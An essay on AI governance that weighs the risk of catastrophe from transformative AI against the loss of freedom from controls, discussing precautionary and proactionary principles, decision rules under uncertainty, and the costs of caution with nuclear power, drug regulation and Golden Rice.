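# How much risk from transformative AI to accept, and what avoiding it would cost in freedom

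## The choice between caution and freedom

AI governance is the laws, treaties and company rules that determine which AI systems people build and how they use them. Much of the debate about it concerns a trade-off between caution and freedom. Advanced AI may bring great benefits but may also cause a catastrophe, and nearly every measure to prevent one restricts researchers, companies, countries or, in some proposals, everyone who owns a powerful computer. Some people want societies to reduce the risk as close to zero as they can. Others think this would sacrifice too many lives and too much liberty and progress, or fear that the people enforcing the controls would become the greater danger.

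### The technology in question

The dispute is mostly about transformative AI, which means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the term is defined by effects, many unremarkable systems would qualify if together they remade work, war and science. Superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The forecast *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has almost the same definition. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) picture cheap machines that could take over nearly all human labour, including scientific research.

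The idea of a singularity starts from the possibility that machines able to do research could use it to improve machines. The singularity would be a period when this drives technological change too fast for people to foresee or steer. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" with a 1993 essay that predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. The process, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

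In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. They think AI could produce such a pace because, by their estimate, the total mental labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than drug development, where experiments are slow.

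If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of change, both camps have a problem. Fixing harms as they appear requires some time between one harm and the next, but regulators are slow too. They cite the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because its rules require 15 days' public notice.

### Why tyranny counts as an existential risk

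An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's good prospects, which includes permanent tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such risks in 2013 as threats to the survival of intelligent life from Earth, or to "its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction kills everyone alive, but for Bostrom and Ord it differs from other disasters because it also prevents everything later generations would have done. A regime that took over the world and could never be removed would also end humanity's open future, even though people would go on living. Ord therefore lists an unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

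Lasting tyranny is oppressive rule that nobody, inside or outside, can remove for generations or forever. The term is slightly broader than what Bostrom and Ord have in mind. A tyranny that fell after two hundred years would not strictly be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would regain its prospects, but about eight generations would have lived and died under it.

Both a fast transition to transformative AI and restraint could reduce freedom, because either could lead to tyranny. Among the dangers of a fast transition, MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies and a takeover, either by AI itself or by the humans who control superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that superintelligence leads to the invention of a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build. Stopping it, they write, could require "extreme and novel forms of global agreement,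 surveillance, restraint, and cooperation". One option they mention is to favour paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency, but an actor with that much power would also be well placed to become a tyrant.

Extinction and permanent tyranny both meet the definition, but they need not be equally bad or equally likely, and nobody has measured the probability of either. The definition also excludes any loss of liberty that people later reverse. Someone who counts only existential risks will therefore disregard ten years of intrusive inspections followed by repeal, and will accept almost any reversible control in exchange for a small gain in safety. An obvious objection is that nobody can guarantee the repeal in advance.

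### Three senses of freedom

People who want to protect freedom from AI, or from AI regulation, do not always mean the same thing by freedom. In the 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty as the absence of interference by other people. A law that forbids a programmer to train a model above a certain size reduces this liberty, whether or not the law is wise.

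The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), thought Berlin's view of freedom as non-interference was too weak. A kind master may leave a slave alone for years, but the slave is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any moment and would answer to nobody. Pettit instead defined freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if they never use it. If a single company controlled the only superintelligence and treated everybody well, the public would already be unfree by Pettit's definition, even though it would so far have lost no freedom by Berlin's.

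A third sense, familiar from the economist Amartya Sen's work on capabilities, is having real options in life. No law forbids a patient to recover from an incurable disease, but recovery becomes an option only when someone finds a cure, and an AI that found one would make the patient freer in this sense. AI can shrink people's options too. The computer scientist Bill Joy took up this worry in an essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, reprints a passage in which people come to rely on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Nobody in the story forbids them to reach for the switch. (The passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombings Joy condemns and whose reasoning he nevertheless felt he had to confront.)

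A single policy can reduce freedom in one of these senses and increase it in another. A law that requires AI companies to obtain a licence interferes with them, so on Berlin's account it is a loss of liberty, though perhaps a justified one. On Pettit's account it need not be a loss, because a rule that citizens can contest and courts can review does not dominate anyone. If such a rule checks a company that nothing else can check, it adds to the public's freedom. But if the licensing office has discretion that no court can review, the office itself becomes a dominating power. The law's effect on people's real options depends on which products it delays and which accidents it prevents, a factual question that no definition of freedom will settle.

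### From giving up research to free development

Risk-averse governance restricts a dangerous technology until someone shows that it is safe enough, while risk-tolerant governance allows it until someone shows that it is harmful, and corrects as harm appears. They differ largely in who has to prove what. The precautionary and proactionary principles are attempts to turn these two attitudes into rules, but most actual positions lie somewhere in between. A policy can also be strict about training the most capable new models and relaxed about what people do with the old ones.

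Joy's essay stands near the risk-averse end. Joy was then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, so he was warning from inside the industry. He was concerned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials, protected information and usually large facilities. Joy thought the newer technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered organism or a robot could also copy itself.

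Joy then considered ways to avoid the danger. Emigration into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow those who left. Defensive shields, such as the immune system of tiny machines that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, could attack the biosphere they were built to protect. The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and therefore "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent he cited biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally and an international convention banned in 1972. Commercial and military uses of the new technologies are hard to separate, so inspectors would have to check compliance on an unprecedented scale, and Joy expected "strong resistance to this loss of privacy and freedom of action". The precedent is also weaker than he suggested,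 because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a very large secret biological weapons programme.

The essay has aged unevenly. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecule-sized assembling machines quite likely within twenty years, and it has not come. He thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030, which now looks a good deal less fanciful than it did. But on the point that matters most for control he seems, so far, to have been wrong about AI, because building the leading systems takes much more than knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) puts the leading companies' spending on the technology and its data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars. Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than a recipe. (A finished model is another matter, since it is a file and people can copy it like one.)

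A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had first alarmed Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that these technologies are inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight are the better course. This answer depends entirely on the technologies being inevitable. If they are, giving up the research only affects who develops them first. But if enough governments could stop the work, the objection fails, and whether they should stop it is still open to argument.

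A temporary halt is milder than relinquishment because the work resumes, but how much milder depends largely on when. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause, with Elon Musk among the supporters, according to Reuters' *Leaders du secteur technologique, les directeurs généraux de Wall Street*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now wants a more open-ended pause, lasting until security and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) are much better, the blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Such a pause would continue until somebody with authority declared the conditions met, which might never happen, whereas a pause of fixed length ends by itself.

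Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, favours pacing but rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, the United States has to stay ahead of China. In practice, the line between pacing and halting is blurred. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while smaller experiments continued.

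Under free development, companies build what they like and answer for harm under ordinary law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in the Reuters round-up, rejects a slowdown and says each laboratory has the responsibility and the motive to train its own models safely. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia sees no need for new regulation because cybersecurity and liability laws already apply. Both must assume that any harm will be small enough for courts to handle, since liability suits would be of little use after a disaster that left no one to bring or answer them.

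Supporters of free development can reply that restraint would do harm immediately, while the disaster is a forecast. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, told CNBC that a moratorium on building data centres would put the United States into recession, though his firm has money at stake. Restraint may also lead to deaths. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that ageing would stop limiting human life soon after superintelligence arrived, in which case slower development would mean that some people now living die who would otherwise have survived.

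### Why the choice is pressing in December 2026

There may be little time left to choose. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, and OpenAI found only a small speed-up of its own on a similar measure. Industry and political leaders disagree openly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the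 brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September. Zuckerberg and Huang have since opposed them. President Trump says the industry needs no new rules, while lawmakers in Washington and many states are drafting some.

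## Rules for deciding when the danger is unknown

A decision rule is a method for choosing among options based on their possible outcomes and, sometimes, the probability of each outcome. The standard rule in economics is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Insurers can use this rule for house fires because thousands of houses burn every year, which gives them data to estimate the probability of a fire. There are no past cases of transformative AI from which to estimate probabilities.

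The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people should distinguish risk, where they can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In a 2024 essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the distinction to AI. He thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. One can always extract a number from an expert, but the social theorist Jon Elster doubted that anyone would act on a political scientist's odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000.

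Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because people's choices can be interpreted as if they had assigned a probability to everything. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still face real uncertainty. This seems right, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do. A government that refuses to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe will still do something, and whether that makes sense will depend on the probability.

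Regulators can sometimes decide with only a range of estimated benefits. If a safety rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. It works when the whole range falls on one side of the cost. The range for transformative AI falls on both sides, because the possible results run from extinction to the end of most disease. This has led to interest in decision rules that don't use probabilities.

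### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. In the *Rio Declaration* of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This is a weak version of the principle, because the measures must still be worth their cost. Applied to AI, it would defeat the argument that governments must wait for proof of danger before they require safety tests. It would not settle which tests to require or whether to halt development.

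Six years later, a group that met at the Wingspread Center in Wisconsin adopted a stronger version. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public." It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective. Under this rule, an AI company would have to show that its next model was harmless before training it. Nobody knows how to prove that about a system that does not yet exist, so the rule would amount to a ban on training new models until safety researchers learn how.

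The philosopher Hans Jonas had already made a moral argument for this attitude in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one, because humanity can live without most improvements but cannot recover from its own destruction. People may gamble with their own fortunes, but not with the existence or essence of humanity. Jonas's rule doesn't require probabilities, so it is easy to apply when only one option has a terrible forecast. But a worldwide halt also has a terrible forecast, because it could lead to a permanent tyranny, which could destroy what Jonas meant by the essence of humanity as surely as extinction would. Jonas does not seem to have thought his rule ruled out coercion, since the same book considers whether an autocratic government might be better able than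 a democracy to impose the sacrifices that survival requires.

### The objection that restriction has risks too

*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that strong precaution gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. This objection is more damaging than the usual complaint that strong precaution is too strict.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the existing limit might have led to over a hundred deaths a year. The proposed stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But poorer people tend to be less healthy, so expensive regulation may itself cause deaths. Estimates of the spending that leads to one additional death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. At the lowest estimate, a $200 million rule would cause nearly thirty deaths a year.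 Sunstein does not vouch for any of these figures, and researchers dispute the effect. But under the strong precautionary principle, a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, so the principle forbids both keeping the existing limit and tightening it.

Precautions can also do harm by delaying benefits or by replacing one risk with another. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A halt to AI would delay medicines and probably leave people poorer than they would otherwise have been. It might also push development into secret military projects.

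Sunstein thinks there is a psychological explanation for why so many people find the principle helpful even if it forbids everything. People feel losses more than forgone gains, trust nature too much, and fear whatever comes easily to mind. They apply the principle to the danger that already has their attention and do not notice the others. Both camps in the AI debate can make this mistake. For example, someone who thinks mostly about surveillance states can take precautions against regulators and overlook the danger from AI itself.

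The Wingspread Statement asks decision makers to examine all the alternatives, "including no action", but gives no way to weigh them. Defenders of the precautionary principle can fall back on the weak version, which Sunstein does not object to, but it leaves most of the choice open. Or they can keep a strong version and apply it only to catastrophes. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) observes that people often deny that there is one consistent precautionary principle, yet more and more of them defend a principle limited to catastrophes.

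### The proactionary principle

Max More is a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, which wants to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he treats the freedom to innovate as critical to humanity and puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Under his principle, officials must count the opportunities a restriction would destroy as well as the damage the technology might do. They should treat natural and man-made dangers alike, and restrict an activity only if its possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". More accuses believers in precaution of ignoring background risk, the harm that infection, hunger and other dangers continue to do each year until a new technology is permitted. He also wants every decision to include a trigger for revisiting it, which for an AI halt would mean at least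 a scheduled review.

Much of *The Proactionary Principle* is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with a presumption in favour of innovation, and for ordinary technologies it is hard to fault. More's examples of what consistent precaution would have prevented include chlorinated water and X-rays. But his approach is poorly suited to a catastrophe that can happen only once. He gives known and proven threats precedence over hypothetical ones, and extinction by AI will remain hypothetical unless it happens. He prefers compensation and repair to prohibition, but neither is possible if no one survives. He also favours acting on threats that are more certain and on threats that are irreversible, but he doesn't say what to do about a threat that is irreversible and very uncertain. A careful reader could therefore use the text to defend either side of the AI debate.

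The sociologist Steve Fuller turned More's principle into a programme for governments. He wrote *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) with Veronika Lipinska. According to David and Meredith's summary in *Book Review Symposium*, the book presents human potential as shackled by the wish to avoid harm and gives citizens a right to liberate science. More starts from individual freedom, whereas Fuller wants the state to take part. Fuller argues for a "proactionary state" in the Breakthrough Institute's interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, and he took the idea to Europe's centre-left parties in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014).

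Pairing risk-taking with a welfare state has some appeal. A state that pools losses from illness could also pool losses from failed experiments, and a society that looks after the injured can try more things. This would answer one serious objection to More, that the people who profit from an innovation are often not the people it hurts. But pooling losses can't cover experiments that might destroy the state itself, since it could then be unable to compensate anyone.

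### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranked list of outcomes, not their probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) with a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or being shot, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B looks like the sensible choice if you know nothing about the odds, but it may not if you know that A will almost certainly bring the $100 and B the slap.

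Many economists reject maximin as a general rule because it seems to require infinite aversion to risk, so that no gain, however large or likely, could justify a slightly worse worst case. Sunstein answers in *‘We simply do not know’* that the objection assumes people have probabilities, when the rule is meant for people who have none. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* also describes a second defence, that a person may give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are clear. A reliable estimate of the danger from AI would remove the case for pessimism based on ignorance, but someone who minds disasters more than they value gains could still rely on the second defence.

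Gardiner recommended maximin only when certain conditions hold. He took three of them from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the other options might bring. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters. According to Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this last requirement.

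Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions, because stabilising emissions would be expensive but manageable. For AI, the condition about gains is the doubtful one. People with incurable diseases care a great deal about what AI might add to medicine, and so do people who think it could defeat ageing. The condition becomes more plausible if a halt only postpones these gains, at least for people young and healthy enough to wait. Rawls's reasoning also assumes that the cautious option is safe. If a halt can end in lasting tyranny, both options have outcomes that people could hardly accept, and Gardiner's conditions no longer single out the halt.

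Some philosophers think he was wrong to look for a core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices of careful navigation, taken together, match people's intuitions about precaution better than any one formula. This approach may suit sailors, who can slow down, take soundings and change course. But somebody has to decide whether to train a particular AI system, and that decision is closer to a single choice.

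Sunstein's own rule is looser. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. It also says that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe, and that politicians delay when precautions impose burdens now but bring benefits much later. His later essay adds a test that doesn't require probabilities. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. If one option could bring 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6, maximin requires the first. But a sensible person would pick the second if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and the difference between 10 and 15 matters a lot.

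The test also guards against spending so much to remove every conceivable catastrophe that a society might have nothing left for hazards that are terrible but not catastrophic and have a 90 per cent chance of happening. The test is imprecise, because regulators must judge roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, and there is no agreed scale for extinction and permanent tyranny. Sunstein admits that no simple rule will work in the hardest cases. He still leans towards caution, concluding that strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, where the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

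### Ruin as a special kind of loss

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, think that most of this discussion confuses ordinary harm, which is local and lets people recover and learn, with ruin, which is total and final. They accept cost-benefit analysis for ordinary harm but reject it for ruin on a global scale, where they would forbid an action until it is nearly certain to be safe.

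Part of their argument is about repetition. If an action carries a probability p of ruin each time, the chance of ruin after n repetitions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in ten thousand, that is about 63 per cent after ten thousand repetitions and over 99 per cent after fifty thousand. Each gamble looks reasonable by itself, but a society that accepts all of them is eventually ruined. This holds as long as the risk does not shrink. If each gamble carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed two in ten thousand. For AI, then, a lot depends on whether safety research lowers the danger of each new generation of models faster than growing capability raises it.

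The other part of the argument is about the size of the harm, which Taleb and colleagues measure by how much is destroyed and for how long, so they count permanent destruction as infinite. Any non-zero chance of an infinite loss then outweighs any finite gain, so there is no need to calculate expected values. This part is much less convincing. Humanity would not have lasted for ever anyway, so its loss is enormous but finite and can go into an expected-value calculation like any other. The argument also assumes that the gains are small by comparison. If advanced AI helped to prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, the gain would be of the same kind as the loss. And if permanent tyranny also counts as ruin, there are infinite losses on both sides, and subtracting one from the other gives no defined answer.

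One could instead pick the option with the smallest probability of ruin and ignore everything else. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses the philosopher Martin Peterson's mathematical argument that the precautionary principle is incoherent when stated precisely. The argument is roughly that always preferring the smaller chance of disaster conflicts with other requirements that look just as reasonable, such as allowing a large enough improvement elsewhere to make up for a tiny increase in that chance.

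The distinction between harm and ruin is a good answer to the charge of paralysis. People who cross the road risk their own lives, and their accidents do not spread. Taleb and colleagues argue that societies can go on experimenting as long as no single failure can bring down the whole system. They would therefore allow nuclear power on a small scale, where accidents stay local, but severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread. Sunstein now thinks the example of modified crops has aged badly. Taleb and colleagues would presumably reply that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. They would be right, but their rule would be hard to lift once it applied, because they give a good safety record very little weight until it is very long.

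They also warn against preventive measures that add something new to a complex system, since these can create new systemic risks, and they prefer to remove the activity that causes the danger. Deciding not to train a larger model fits this advice, but creating a world authority with the power to inspect every data centre does not, because it would be a large new structure with dangers of its own.

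### The rules applied to one choice

An example with invented numbers helps show where the rules differ. Suppose that building transformative AI now has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which counts as 0. An enforced halt has a 95 per cent chance of a safe world without the benefits of AI, worth 40, and a 5 per cent chance of a lasting tyranny, worth −10 on the assumption that life under it would be worse than no life at all.

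The expected value of building is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. For the halt it is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × (−10) = 37.5. Maximin has a reputation for extreme caution, but it also favours building, despite the 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. This is because the worst outcome of building, extinction, is valued at 0, while the worst outcome of the halt, tyranny, is valued at −10.

If the list leaves out tyranny, the halt is worth 40 whatever happens, and maximin picks it, even though the danger from AI has not changed. If tyranny stays on the list but the halt ends in a safe launch, worth 95 instead of 100 because of the delay, the expected value of halting rises to 0.95 × 95 − 0.5 = 89.75, almost the same as building now.

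| Option | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 (90%) | Extinction, 0 (10%) | 90 | 0 |
| Halt that never ends | 40 (95%) | Tyranny, −10 (5%) | 37.5 | −10 |
| Halt that never ends, tyranny left off | 40 (100%) | None listed | 40 | 40 |
| Halt that ends in a safe launch | 95 (95%) | Tyranny, −10 (5%) | 89.75 | −10 |

Expected value would favour a permanent halt only if the probability of extinction exceeded 62.5 per cent, but it would favour a halt that ends in a safe launch if that probability exceeded just 10.25 per cent. Two people who both maximise expected value and agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about a halt because only one of them expects it to end. A rule of choosing the smaller chance of ruin, in the spirit of Taleb and colleagues, favours the halt at first, since halting carries a 5 per cent chance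 of ruin and building carries 10 per cent. But if the halt continued and each decade brought a fresh 5 per cent chance of tyranny, the total would pass 14 per cent in the third decade, and the same rule would favour building.

The result also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. Someone who thinks life under tyranny is still better than extinction would give tyranny a value above 0, and maximin would then pick the halt. Someone who counts all the generations that extinction would prevent would put extinction far below 0, and might have to lower the value of permanent tyranny too.

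In this example, the result depends more on which outcomes are listed and whether the halt ends than on which rule is chosen. An open-ended pause such as Paul Christiano's could be worth close to 95 or close to 40 on this scale, depending on whether the safety research succeeds and the people in charge then lift the pause.

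## What caution and permissiveness cost with earlier technologies

Invented probabilities can show where decision rules disagree, but they can't show how caution and permissiveness have worked out in practice. Governments have shut nuclear plants, held back medicines and crops, and left poisons on sale for decades, and researchers have estimated some of the consequences. Nearly all of these estimates compare what happened with what would have happened under another policy. Much of the dispute is about the second outcome, because nobody observed it.

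### Nuclear power after Fukushima

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months. Electricity companies burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised their prices. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) investigated whether people died because they heated their homes less.

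Electricity prices mostly rose more in regions that had relied on nuclear power. Household prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region between January 2011 and December 2014, but by 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Companies had to justify each increase by their costs and get government approval, so the economists treated the increases as unrelated to household demand. Using monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014, they estimated that a 10 per cent price rise cut household use by about 3 per cent and made freezing hours deadlier, chiefly through cardiovascular disease. They attribute 1,280 deaths in these cities to higher prices from 2011 to 2014, about a fifth of all deaths from freezing weather there.

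The paper also gives a national figure of over 4,500 deaths, which is much less reliable. The 21 cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, and the national figure is based on the assumption that everyone else has the same weather and reacts in the same way. But the effect appears only below freezing, and the cities in the Tokyo region have about 43 freezing hours a year, while Sapporo in the north has about 2,000.

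Neidell and colleagues conclude that the shutdown killed more people than the accident, but this depends on the extrapolated national figure. They cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, which together slightly exceed the 1,280 deaths in the cities. One could argue that the evacuation was itself a precaution, and that its deaths should be counted as deaths from caution. Either way, closing the remaining reactors could save lives only by preventing another accident, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely that was.

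Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 and the rest by 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from German power plants between 2010 and 2019 to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors closed in 2011 had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

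Researchers calculate these deaths rather than count them from death certificates, and the totals vary with the method. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, the 2019 draft of the same research put the cost at $12.2 billion a year, well above the published range. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, which seems to imply a considerably lower yearly rate. Still, the harm is substantial in all of these estimates.

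Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, concedes that the benefits of a phase-out, which are the accidents and waste problems it prevents, are difficult to quantify. The published paper nevertheless concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. That is probably right for Germany, where coal replaced nuclear power, but it would be less clear in a country that could replace its reactors with wind and hydroelectric power.

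### Medicines

A German company, Chemie Grünenthal, began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug damaged embryos, and the usual estimate is that more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, though nobody kept a full register and the number leaves out miscarriages. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety was poor. Her early doubts were about nerve damage. The delay protected Americans from birth defects that nobody had yet linked to the drug, and the link came to light through cases in Europe.

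Congress responded with the drug amendments of 1962. Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the older law. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed a 180-day limit on reviews, and gave the agency power over clinical tests.

The economist Peltzman counted new drugs containing a chemical compound that nobody had sold before. Their number fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. He estimated that there would have been about 41 a year without the amendments, by projecting forward the earlier relationship between introductions and the size of the drug market. The United States also fell behind Britain, going from slightly more new compounds than Britain before the amendments to only about half as many in the late 1960s.

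Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs would have been useless, which might have made the law worthwhile. Sales of new drugs had mostly held up as doctors gained experience with them, which would not have happened if advertising alone had sold them. He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, far more than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases.

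Peltzman's calculation leaves drug safety to a companion study, so it omits the benefit of any disaster the law prevented. The law may also explain less of the fall from 41.5 to 16.1 than those figures suggest. Drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to market conditions, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. Thalidomide might also have made companies and doctors more careful even if Congress had done nothing.

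Congress later tried to speed up drug reviews. From 1992, companies paid the FDA fees and the agency accepted deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 lost through drugs that the agency later withdrew.

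They call the second figure an extreme upper bound, but the loss from a single drug may have been many times larger. Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks. In *The Lancet* in 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and cited a fatality rate of 44 per cent for such cases. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, even the lower estimate implies a loss of more than 600,000 years. Another FDA official dismissed the numbers as the product of a model, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even without the deadlines. But if Graham was even roughly right, one mistake could cancel the gains from years of faster approvals.

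Slow approval may also stop companies from developing drugs at all. Chorniy, Blair and Bailey (2020), in *FDA Drug Review Reforms*, found that a three-month delay in marketing was associated with one fewer drug in development for the same kind of disease. This is a correlation, and it may arise because some diseases have both slower reviews and more difficult science. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes a recent report that values approvals one to six years faster at trillions of dollars. That total depends heavily on how many bad drugs would get through, and Vioxx suggests that a few of them could affect it more than all the others.

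### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) used a pessimistic forecast of the rice's health benefits to estimate the effect of a ten-year delay, from 2002, in introducing it in India. They estimated that the delay took away 1.4 million years of healthy life through blindness, illness and early death.

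The two economists also calculated that the Indian government was acting as if the rice carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year. In their model, opponents gain most by raising new doubts just before a decision, whether or not the doubts are justified.

The weak point is the assumption that Golden Rice was ready in 2002. Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* summarises research by the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover, who found that the rice had performed poorly in Philippine test plots. Breeders there had not applied for approval by 2016. "GMO opponents have not been the problem," Stone said. Protesters had destroyed one of many plots. Meanwhile, the Philippines had greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

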